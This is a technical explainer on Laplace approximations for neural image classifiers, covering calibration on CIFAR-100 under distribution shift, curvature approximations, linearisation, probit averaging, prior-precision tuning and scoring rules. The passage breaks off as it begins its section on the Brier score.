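# Laplace Approximations for Image Classifiers under Distribution Shift: Predictive Performance and Calibration on CIFAR-100

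## What an image classifier's probabilities are and how they can be wrong

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for every class on a fixed list, such as 0.7 for fox, 0.2 for wolf, and the remaining 0.1 spread over the other classes. Most classifiers are now neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers (weights) set by training on labelled examples. People act on the probabilities, for instance by sending doubtful cases to a human expert, so predictions given a probability of 0.7 should be right about 70% of the time, but often they aren't. A Laplace approximation is one way to try to correct this. It keeps the trained network, places a bell-shaped distribution around its weights, and averages predictions over that distribution instead of using a single setting of the weights. Correcting the probabilities this way is hardest when the pictures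 change after training, for example because of fog, blur or a different camera.

### CIFAR-100

Researchers have run much of that test on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes it as having 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images, for a total of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. All are 32 by 32 pixels. The classes fall into 20 superclasses of five, such as trees (maple, oak, palm, pine, willow) and small mammals (hamster, mouse, rabbit, shrew, squirrel). CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, with 5,000 training images for each. CIFAR-100 is much harder because a network must distinguish similar classes, such as mouse and shrew, in such small images and with a tenth as many training examples per class.

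### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier outputs one real number per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. For three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability to 0.87 but leaves the predicted class unchanged. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so it does not measure whether the logits are too far apart, which would make the confidence too high.

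Training tends to widen the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy on new images. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, averaged over the training images. In the three-class example, doubling the logits cuts the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the top class is the true one, and raises it from 1.41 to 2.14 if the runner-up is. Doubling therefore lowers the average loss as long as the network is right on more than about 74% of such images. A large network is eventually right on nearly all of its training images, so the training loss keeps falling as the logits grow. The network is right less often on new images, where the same growth makes its probabilities worse.

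In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network (ResNet), a design with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-100. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its cross-entropy on those images rose, so its probabilities were getting worse even as it classified more images correctly. Deeper and wider networks also had worse probabilities, as did networks trained with weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these was the cause.

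### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Suppose a second network predicts the same classes for the same 100 images, but with confidence 0.95 each time. It also gets 80 right, but at that confidence about 5 errors would be expected, not 20, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A hospital that sent every prediction with confidence below 0.9 to a doctor would send none of these, including the 20 errors. A network that was right 80 times out of 100 at confidence 0.6 would be underconfident.

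Guo and colleagues tested a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 and found an error rate of 27.83% and an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 16.53%. LeNet, a much older five-layer network, had a higher error rate of 44.92% but a lower ECE of 4.85%.

This does not hold for all neural networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found no general trend for newer or more accurate image models to be worse calibrated, and ranked two designs without convolutions among the best. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that three newer models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the older Vision Transformer. Whether a network is overconfident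 or underconfident depends on its design and training, so any method that simply lowers confidence will help some networks and hurt others.

### When the pictures change

All of these figures except those from 2021 were measured on test images drawn from the same source as the training images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that most calibration research was long limited to this setting. Outside the laboratory, the source changes. Any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on is called distribution shift.

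*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) separates two situations. In the first, the input has changed but still belongs to a known class, such as a fox photographed in fog. Accuracy and calibration can be measured as usual because the input has a true label, and a good classifier's confidence should fall at the same rate as its accuracy. In the second, the input belongs to none of the classifier's classes, as when a network trained on CIFAR-10 receives a photograph of a house number. Every answer is then wrong, so calibration can't be measured in the usual way, and the best a classifier can do is give low confidence. A classifier that successfully detects house numbers as unfamiliar may still give the wrong probabilities for foxes in fog.

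Shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy. Hekler and colleagues measured this on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs for the ImageNet classes. The ECE of the older models, including ResNet, rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The ECE of the newer models fell because they were underconfident before the shift, which narrowed the gap between their confidence and their accuracy. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) sketch why a single network goes wrong far from its training data. The network has learned one function, which extends beyond the data, and softmax can turn the extrapolated logits into a probability close to 1 without any evidence to support it.

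### Averaging over a posterior

The Bayesian response starts from the fact that many settings of the weights fit the training images about equally well. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data. Bayes' theorem gives each setting a probability, the posterior, in proportion to how well it explains the labels and how plausible it was beforehand (the prior):

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \int p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta$$

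Ordinary training already fits this scheme. As Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, explain, total cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of $p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$, and weight decay is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Minimising their sum finds the peak of the posterior, the maximum a posteriori or MAP estimate. A MAP network then predicts from that peak alone. A Bayesian prediction is an average, written $\mathbb{E}$, over all settings of the weights, with each setting weighted by its posterior probability:

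$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}\big[\,p(y \mid x, \theta)\,\big]$$

Suppose only two settings of the network's weights were plausible, and equally so. On a sharp photograph both give 0.95 for fox, and so does their average. On a foggy one the first still gives 0.95 but the second gives 0.15, so the average drops to 0.55. Averaging therefore lowers confidence where the plausible networks disagree. The field's hope, as stated in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023), is that explanations which agree on the training data should disagree on unfamiliar data, but nothing guarantees this. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) warns that even an exact average need not be robust to shift if the model is wrong to begin with.

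A prediction can be uncertain even when the networks agree. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give the standard division between aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the observations, and epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance about which weights are right. If every plausible network gives 0.5 to mouse and 0.5 to shrew, the uncertainty is aleatoric and averaging the networks changes nothing. If half of them give 1.0 to mouse and the other half give 1.0 to shrew, the average is still 0.5 each, but all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

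Many of CIFAR-100's labels are unreliable. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag 2,235 suspicious labels among the 10,000 test images and showed each flagged image to five paid workers. For 585 images, 5.85% of the test set, fewer than three of the five agreed with the official label. A majority chose the same other class for 318 of these, and the workers reached no majority for 210. A network that assigns probability 0.999 to what such an image really shows is penalized heavily if the official label is different, so even a network that recognizes every image correctly should be somewhat less confident on this dataset.

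Kendall and Gal also define epistemic uncertainty as the part that enough data would explain away, but whether more data helps depends on where it comes from. Young (2026) gives a counterexample in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. A hidden coin toss determines the label in region 1, while labels in region 0 are random and unrelated to the coin. If all the training data comes from region 0, no amount of it helps predict the label in region 1, though a single observation from region 1 would determine it. Similarly, another million clear photographs may not reduce a classifier's uncertainty about foggy ones. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers should drop the aleatoric-epistemic split because it has come to carry too many meanings. The split remains useful here only for separating doubt about the weights, which averaging over weights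 addresses, from label noise, which a network has to represent in some other way.

The exact average cannot be computed because the constant $Z$ is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, and no formula for it exists when the weights act through many nonlinear layers. Summing over a grid is also infeasible, since allowing just two values for each of a million weights would give about $10^{301{,}030}$ settings. Some methods draw samples from the true posterior, but the classic one, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, needs gradients over the full training set at every step. Practical methods therefore replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, and the Laplace approximation uses a Gaussian centred on the MAP weights.

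### The rival methods

Any such method needs some advantage over alternatives that use fewer computing resources or are better established. The MAP network itself uses the fewest, with one training run, one stored set of weights and one pass through the network per image.

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a single number $T$, so $T = 2$ turns the logits 4, 2 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0. This never changes the predicted class. Guo and colleagues chose $T$ to minimise cross-entropy on 5,000 held-out images, which took a fraction of a second, and the ECE of their 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. The main requirement is held-out labelled data. The method's weakness is that $T$ is fitted to clean images and then applied to all images. Hekler and colleagues found that, for EVA at the strongest of five levels of image corruption, the ECE was 0.034 higher with temperature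 scaling than with no correction.

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend using five. Each network sees the whole training set in a different random order; training each on its own resampled portion made results worse. Five networks need five times as much storage as one, and five times as much computation to train and run. Many researchers treat disagreement among the networks as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but Young proves that when the networks fit their training data exactly, the disagreement is noise left over from the random starting weights, and a training setting determines its scale. This is a reason to distrust that measure, but experiments are still needed to show whether the averaged probabilities are good.

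Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step to limit overfitting, and it is normally used only during training. Gal and Ghahramani keep dropout on during prediction, pass each image through the network many times with different units switched off, and average the results. They show that this amounts to averaging over an approximate posterior. If the network was already trained with dropout, the method requires no extra training or storage. Prediction takes one pass per sample, but the passes can run in parallel.

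SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, fits a Gaussian to weights that the network passes through late in training. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) trained their CIFAR networks for 300 epochs (passes over the training data). They recorded the weights once per epoch after epoch 160, keeping the learning rate high so that the weights kept moving. The mean of these snapshots is the centre of the Gaussian, and their spread determines its width and main directions. Training takes about as much computation as training one network, but SWAG has to store two extra copies of the weights, plus one for each recent snapshot kept. The largest increase is in the computation needed for prediction. Maddox and colleagues drew 30 sets of weights at test time, and for each set they had to pass training images through the network again to update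 its batch-normalisation statistics (running averages used to rescale the signals between layers).

The extra work improved results on clean CIFAR-100 images. With a 164-layer residual network, Maddox and colleagues report an average test cross-entropy of 0.6595 for a single SWAG model, 0.6922 for an ensemble of three ordinary networks and 0.6478 for an ensemble of five. Averaging three SWAG models gave the lowest value, 0.6178.

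## How a Laplace approximation changes a trained classifier's probabilities

A Laplace approximation puts a Gaussian over the network's weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss at the point where training ended. It therefore works on a finished network, including one that somebody else trained, whereas SWAG sets the width from the path the weights take late in training. Passing the Gaussian through the network gives a Gaussian over the logits, and averaging the softmax over that distribution gives the new probabilities.

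### A Gaussian from the curvature of the loss

Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the total training loss: cross-entropy summed over the training images, plus a weight-decay term $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. The number $\lambda$ is the prior precision, the strength of the pull of the weights towards zero. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$. Near the MAP weights, a second-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss with a bowl:

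$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})^\top H\, (\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

The first-order term is missing because the slope of the loss is zero at a minimum. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for every pair of weights. The exponential of minus a bowl is a Gaussian, so

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\theta_{\text{MAP}}, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = H^{-1}$$

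If a network had only one weight and $H$ were 25, the variance would be 1/25 and the standard deviation 0.2. With a much flatter loss, say $H = 0.25$, the standard deviation would be 2.

The Gaussian approximates the posterior only near one solution. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) point out in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* that no general theory guarantees that it resembles the whole posterior outside some idealised limits, such as infinitely wide networks.

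Training also rarely stops at an exact minimum. As Faller and Martin (2026) explain in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, trained networks usually sit at saddle points, where the loss curves downwards in some directions. The Hessian then has negative eigenvalues, and its inverse is not a valid covariance matrix. The standard remedy is to replace the part of the Hessian that comes from the data with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN):

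$$G = \sum_{n=1}^{N} J_n^\top \Lambda_n J_n, \qquad \Lambda_n = \operatorname{diag}(p_n) - p_n p_n^\top, \qquad \Sigma = (G + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The Jacobian $J_n$ contains the rates at which each logit for training image $n$ changes with each weight. $\Lambda_n$ is the curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits, and $p_n$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so adding $\lambda I$ makes the sum invertible.

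$\Lambda_n$ depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the label. With two classes it reduces to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$. An image that the network classifies with near-certainty therefore adds almost nothing to the curvature. Large networks classify most of their training images this confidently, so $G$ can be small and the width of the Gaussian can depend heavily on $\lambda$.

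### Making the curvature matrix small enough

For a network with $P$ weights, storing the full matrix takes on the order of $P^2$ numbers, and inverting it takes on the order of $P^3$ operations. With ten million weights, the matrix would have $10^{14}$ entries and fill 400 terabytes at four bytes each, so every practical version of the method discards most of it.

The diagonal approximation keeps one number per weight and treats all weights as independent. KFAC treats only weights in different layers as independent. Within each layer, it approximates the curvature by the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other describes how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer that maps 512 features to 100 logits has 51,200 weights, excluding biases, so its full curvature matrix has about 2.6 billion entries. The diagonal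 has 51,200 entries, and the two KFAC matrices, 512 by 512 and 100 by 100, have about 272,000 in total.

Last-layer Laplace applies the Gaussian only to the weights of the final linear layer and keeps all earlier layers fixed. Daxberger and colleagues made this the default in their software package, laplace. The logits are a linear function of these weights, so the GGN equals the true Hessian for this layer. Because the earlier layers are fixed, the method ignores uncertainty in the features they compute, even when fog makes those features misleading.

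Raha and colleagues prove that when Laplace is applied to any subset of the weights, such as the last layer, the variance of the predictions is on average no greater than with Laplace over all weights and the same prior. The gap shrinks as the subset grows. Their main proof is for regression, with an extension to classification, and it averages over inputs from the training distribution. A lower prior precision can make up the missing variance on average, but not necessarily on the images where it is missing.

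A low-rank approximation keeps a few directions in weight space, each of which may combine many weights. These are often the directions with the greatest curvature, but Faller and Martin look for the $s$ directions that best reproduce the variance of the predictions. This cuts the stored covariance from $P^2$ to $s^2$ numbers. In their experiments, a subspace with fewer than 1% as many dimensions as the network has weights could closely match full Laplace. Computing the best subspace is usually infeasible, so they also provide an approximation to it that needs less computation. Closely matching full Laplace doesn't guarantee good probabilities, because full Laplace is itself an approximation.

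### Why the network is linearised

The most direct way to predict with the Gaussian, averaging the softmax outputs of networks whose weights are sampled from it, works badly. In *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) describe severe underfitting, with many of the sampled networks failing to fit even the training data. They trace the problem to directions in weight space that the data do not constrain.

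The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 produce 5 million logits, so a network with 11 million weights has at least 6 million independent directions in which a tiny step changes none of the training logits. $G$ is zero along all of these directions, so only the prior limits the Gaussian, and its variance there is $1/\lambda$. Sampled weights move far in these directions, and steps that large do change the logits.

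Roy and colleagues use a network with two weights, $f(x) = w_1 \operatorname{ReLU}(w_2 x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose both weights are 1 and the only training input is $x = 1$, which gives an output of 1. If $w_1$ rises by $t$ and $w_2$ falls by $t$, the effects on the output cancel to first order. The exact output is $(1+t)(1-t) = 1 - t^2$ for $t$ between $-1$ and 1, which falls to zero at $t = 1$. With a prior precision of 1, about one sample in six moves at least that far in either direction along this line.

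Linearisation removes the problem by replacing the network with its first-order expansion in the weights:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x, \theta) = f(x, \theta_{\text{MAP}}) + J(x)\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

In the two-weight example, the linearised output stays at 1 for every $t$. Linearising can improve predictions, even though it is a further approximation, because the GGN is exactly the Hessian of the linearised network, so the Gaussian fits that network rather than the original one. Roy and colleagues also found that underfitting eased when they added training data while keeping the number of weights fixed. This follows from their explanation, since more data leave fewer directions free.

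Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of linearisation in a small regression test in *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*. They fitted a three-layer network to noisy samples of a sine wave and tuned the prior precision in four ways. With the full curvature matrix over all weights, the linearised network had a lower NLL than the non-linearised one under all four tuning methods, for instance 0.85 against 4.30. With a diagonal matrix, it had the lower NLL under only two, so the advantage of linearisation is less certain when the curvature approximation is crude.

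The linearised logits are a linear function of Gaussian weights, so they are Gaussian too:

$$f(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(m(x),\, V(x)\big), \qquad m(x) = f(x, \theta_{\text{MAP}}), \qquad V(x) = J(x)\,\Sigma\, J(x)^\top$$

The means are the logits of the MAP network, so Laplace adds only the covariance $V$. An image's logits have a large variance when they are sensitive to weight changes that the training data did not rule out. For last-layer Laplace, the expansion is exact because the logits are already linear in the last-layer weights.

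### From Gaussian logits to probabilities

The average of softmax over a Gaussian has no exact formula, but with two classes, a good approximation takes three steps. Let $a$ be the logit for the first class, with mean $m$ and variance $v$, so that the class has probability $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, the logistic function. The first step replaces the logistic function with $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, which has the same slope at zero and almost the same shape. Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. The second step averages this replacement over the Gaussian, which gives exactly $\Phi\big(m/\sqrt{8/\pi + v}\big)$. The third step converts the result back to a logistic function, which gives $\sigma\big(m/\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}\big)$.

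The multi-class probit approximation applies the same shrinkage to every logit and then takes softmax:

$$p_c \approx \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{m_c}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v_c / 8}}\right)$$

Here $v_c$ is the variance of the logit for class $c$, taken from the diagonal of $V$. For example, softmax turns the logits 4, 2 and 0 into the probabilities 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If each logit has variance 8, the divisor is $\sqrt{1+\pi} \approx 2.04$. The logits become 1.97, 0.98 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.66, 0.25 and 0.09.

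When all the variances are equal, as in this example, the formula is equivalent to temperature scaling at a temperature of 2.04. Unlike a fitted temperature, this one varies from image to image. A second image with the same logits but a variance of 0.5 would have a temperature of 1.09 and a top probability of 0.84. Laplace can therefore improve on a single temperature only if the variance is larger on the images where the network is more overconfident.

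Unequal logit variances can change the predicted class. A logit of 4 with variance 8 shrinks to 1.97, which is below a logit of 3 with no variance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that this cannot happen with two classes and one logit, because dividing the logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

The probit formula also ignores whether logits vary together. Suppose two classes have logits with means 2 and 0, each with variance 8. Softmax of the means gives the first class a probability of 0.88. If the two logits always rise and fall by the same amount, their difference never changes and the correct average probability is still 0.88. If they vary independently, it is about 0.68. The probit formula gives 0.73 in both cases.

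Monte Carlo averaging takes these correlations into account. It draws many logit vectors from the Gaussian, applies softmax to each and averages the results. This takes little computation because the draws don't require additional passes through the network. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) reports timings for a wide residual network with 100 classes, using batches of 256 images and independent logits. The overhead was about 4.5% for 1,000 samples and 0.1% for the probit formula. Speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer the formula on CIFAR-100, although it matters more with many classes, where handling the full covariance of the logits requires much more computation.

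The two methods also gave similar results in their CIFAR-10 test of last-layer Laplace, with an ECE of 0.0102 for 1,000 samples and 0.0121 for the probit formula. The Laplace bridge, which replaces the distribution of the probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution (a standard family of distributions over probability vectors), had an ECE of 0.59. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues compared each formula's result with an average of 10,000 samples, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The divergence was 0.033 for the probit formula and 1.79 for the Laplace bridge.

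Their own proposal is to change the output function so that the average becomes easier to compute. The network applies $\Phi$ to each logit separately and divides by the sum over classes. Since the Gaussian average of $\Phi$ is exact, the prediction is approximately

$$p_c \approx \frac{\Phi\big(m_c/\sqrt{1+v_c}\big)}{\sum_j \Phi\big(m_j/\sqrt{1+v_j}\big)}$$

The remaining error comes from averaging the numerator and the denominator separately. A second version replaces $\Phi$ with the logistic function (sigmoid) and applies the probit shrinkage inside it. On ImageNet, both versions had a divergence of about 0.006 from the sampled average. Neither can simply be added to a trained softmax network, because Mucsányi and colleagues train the network with the new output function and a different loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question.

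The comparison of the three output functions used clean CIFAR-100 images and a wide residual network with last-layer KFAC Laplace. The ranges are two standard deviations over five runs.

| Output function | NLL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.922 ± 0.013 | 78.23% |
| $\Phi$ | 0.888 ± 0.009 | 78.90% |
| Sigmoid | 0.942 ± 0.014 | 78.05% |

$\Phi$ improved the NLL by 0.034, while the sigmoid did not improve it. The gain may not come from better averaging, because changing the output function and the loss to the sigmoid version on ImageNet lowered the NLL from 0.937 to 0.915 before Mucsányi and colleagues added a Laplace approximation.

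### Choosing the prior precision

Changing the prior precision $\lambda$ changes the variance of the logits but not their mean. In a direction where the data provide curvature $g$, the variance of the weights is $1/(g+\lambda)$, and in a free direction, where $g = 0$, it is $1/\lambda$. Suppose the variance of 8 in the three-class example came entirely from free directions, with $\lambda = 1$. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 would reduce the variance to 0.8 and raise the top probability from 0.66 to 0.83. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.1 would increase the variance to 80 and reduce the top probability to 0.45. For two classes, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence falls steadily as $\lambda$ falls and approaches that of the MAP network as $\lambda$ goes to infinity.

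The weight decay used in training should in principle fix $\lambda$, but researchers usually tune $\lambda$ afterwards and keep the weights as they are. The Gaussian is then no longer centred on the peak of the posterior for the new $\lambda$. Tuned this way, $\lambda$ works much like a temperature, since it is a single number that controls how much the method softens its predictions.

One way to choose it is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the constant $Z$ in Bayes' theorem, for which Laplace gives an estimate:

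$$\log Z \approx \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta_{\text{MAP}}) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta_{\text{MAP}}\rVert^2 + \frac{P}{2}\log\lambda - \frac{1}{2}\log\det(G + \lambda I) + \text{constant}$$

This needs no held-out images. Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives a condition that is easier to read:

$$\lambda \lVert\theta_{\text{MAP}}\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{g_i}{g_i + \lambda}$$

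The $g_i$ are the eigenvalues of $G$. Each term in the sum is close to 1 for a direction that the data determine well and close to 0 for one that they barely constrain, so the sum is roughly the number of well-determined directions. The chosen precision is this sum divided by the squared length of the weight vector.

The other way is to try many values of $\lambda$ and keep the one with the lowest NLL on held-out images. Weber and colleagues say that this often gives better predictions but takes more computation, because every candidate requires a new set of predictions. In *σTransfer*, Bergna, Ruiz Mazo and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this computation by tuning $\lambda$ on a narrow network and reusing it on a wide one. This requires training both networks under a particular scaling scheme and rescaling the prior of each layer to match. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, tuning at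 width 128 instead of 4,096 made the search about 5,000 times faster and raised the NLL by 0.002.

Neither criterion contains information about shifted images. Kristiadi and colleagues reject validation NLL for their purpose because it covers only points close to the training data. They choose $\lambda$ by combining the NLL on ordinary validation images with a reward for low confidence on images of random noise. The noise images provide evidence from outside the training distribution, but they have no true class, so they cannot show how confident the classifier should be about a foggy image of a fox.

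### The same function with different weights

The Laplace variance also depends on how the weights are scaled, which ought not to matter when the network's function stays the same. Multiplying all the weights entering a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing all the weights leaving it by 10 does not change the function. In the two-weight network, $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and $w_1 = 0.1$, $w_2 = 10$ give the same output for every input, but the output's sensitivities to the weights differ. With $\lambda = 10$ and one training point at $x = 1$ that contributes a curvature of 1 in the output, the linearised variance of the output at that point is 0.17 for the first pair of weights and 0.91 for the second.

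Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that choosing $\lambda$ by marginal likelihood does not remove the effect of rescaling. Rescaling changes both the squared length of the weights and the curvature, but the prior term $\lambda I$ does not change to match. They randomly rescaled the units of a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, in 20 ways that left its function unchanged. The selected $\lambda$ varied by a factor of 4.1, and the probability of a class for the same image differed by up to 0.26 between versions.

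On CIFAR-100, randomly rescaling the weights before applying Laplace changed its effect on NLL from an improvement to a deterioration. Pal and Rai applied last-layer Laplace to a ResNet-50 with an accuracy of about 79%. The MAP network had an NLL of 0.880 and an average confidence of 0.90. Laplace on the weights as trained lowered the NLL to 0.759 and the confidence to 0.81. After random rescaling, the same procedure gave an average NLL of 1.036 and a confidence of 0.56, which is far too low. With a ResNet-101, accuracy also fell, from 81.05% for the MAP network to 80.82% with Laplace and 80.14% with Laplace after rescaling.

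Nobody rescales a network at random before using it, so these figures show what can go wrong more than what usually does. Pal and Rai propose bringing the weights entering and leaving each unit into a standard balance before fitting the Laplace approximation. This changed almost nothing on the trained ResNets, so those networks were already well balanced, which they credit partly to batch normalisation. Batch normalisation layers cause a separate scaling problem, for which other researchers have proposed a different prior, the g-prior.

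A plain convolutional network without normalisation did have the problem straight after training. On CIFAR-10, KFAC Laplace over all its layers gave an average confidence of 0.53 and an accuracy of 77%. Balancing the weights first raised the confidence to 0.64 and lowered the NLL from 0.877 to 0.734. The network was still underconfident by 13 percentage points, so scaling explains only part of the excess softening.

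Tuning $\lambda$ on held-out images partly protects against changes in feature scale. In last-layer Laplace, multiplying all features by the same factor has the same effect as changing $\lambda$, so a search over $\lambda$ would undo the rescaling, but it cannot do so when each feature is multiplied by a different factor, because $\lambda$ is a single number.

### Confidence far from the training data

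The best-known theoretical argument for Laplace concerns inputs very far from the training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. If an image $x$ is multiplied by a growing number $\delta$, then $\delta x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there the logits grow linearly with $\delta$, and for almost every $x$ the confidence approaches 1. Temperature scaling does not prevent this, because logits divided by a constant still grow.

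A Gaussian over the weights changes the limit. The standard deviation of the logit also grows in proportion to $\delta$, so the ratio in the probit formula levels off. If the logit is $2\delta$ with variance $0.5\delta^2$, the shrunken logit is 1.83 at $\delta = 1$ and 4.40 at $\delta = 10$, and it never exceeds 4.51. For last-layer Laplace, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that for any input $x$

$$\lim_{\delta \to \infty} \text{confidence}(\delta x) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\sqrt{\pi \kappa / 8}}\right)$$

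where $w$ is the vector of final-layer MAP weights and $\kappa$ is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance $\Sigma$. A similar bound holds for a Gaussian over all layers. If the layers before the last have no bias terms, the confidence also stays at or below its limit from some finite distance onwards.

The theorem assumes two classes, a ReLU network, a Gaussian over the weights and the probit approximation. The all-layer case also assumes linearisation. Kristiadi and colleagues found similar behaviour in experiments with more classes but did not extend the proof to them. The bound can also be very weak. In the numerical example, the confidence levels off at 0.989. For a Laplace posterior, $\kappa$ is $1/(g+\lambda)$, where $g$ is the largest eigenvalue of the curvature, so the bound depends on the direction that the data determine best. With $g = 1{,}000$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\lVert w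 \rVert = 2$, the bound differs from 1 by less than $10^{-43}$.

The theorem's bound applies in the limit, as an input moves off towards infinity. Fog and blur keep every pixel within the normal range of brightness, so the bound cannot be used to predict how confident the network will be on a corrupted photograph.

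## The scores used to judge predictions, and how they disagree

Researchers judge a classifier's probabilities with several scores, which can rank the same two classifiers differently. This matters for Laplace approximations because they usually change a network's confidence much more than its accuracy.

Accuracy is the share of images on which the class with the highest probability is the true one. It cannot distinguish between two forecasters that always pick the same class but give it different probabilities. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, one forecaster might give its pick a probability of 0.9 on every image and the other 0.6, with each spreading the remainder evenly over the other 99 classes. If the pick is right on 80% of clean images and 50% of corrupted ones, both forecasters have an accuracy of 80% on clean images and 50% on corrupted ones. Ranking one above the other requires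 a score that uses the probabilities themselves.

### Negative log-likelihood

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the cross-entropy loss computed on test images. For $N$ images $x_n$ with true classes $y_n$,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n)$$

The 0.9 forecaster has an NLL of $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$ on an image it gets right and $-\log(0.1/99) = 6.90$ on one it gets wrong. For the 0.6 forecaster, the values are 0.511 and 5.51. At 80% accuracy the averages are

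$$0.8 \times 0.105 + 0.2 \times 6.90 = 1.46 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 0.511 + 0.2 \times 5.51 = 1.51$$

so the 0.9 forecaster is slightly better. At 50% accuracy the averages are 3.50 and 3.01, and the 0.6 forecaster is clearly better. The two are level at the accuracy $a$ where the gain from higher confidence on correct predictions equals the loss on wrong ones:

$$a \log\frac{0.9}{0.6} = (1-a)\log\frac{0.4}{0.1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\log 4}{\log 6} \approx 0.77$$

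The 99 cancels, so the break-even accuracy would be the same with 10 classes or 1,000.

NLL depends heavily on very small probabilities, which Ovadia and colleagues list as a drawback. Lowering the true class's probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to an image's NLL, although the difference would affect few decisions.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class:

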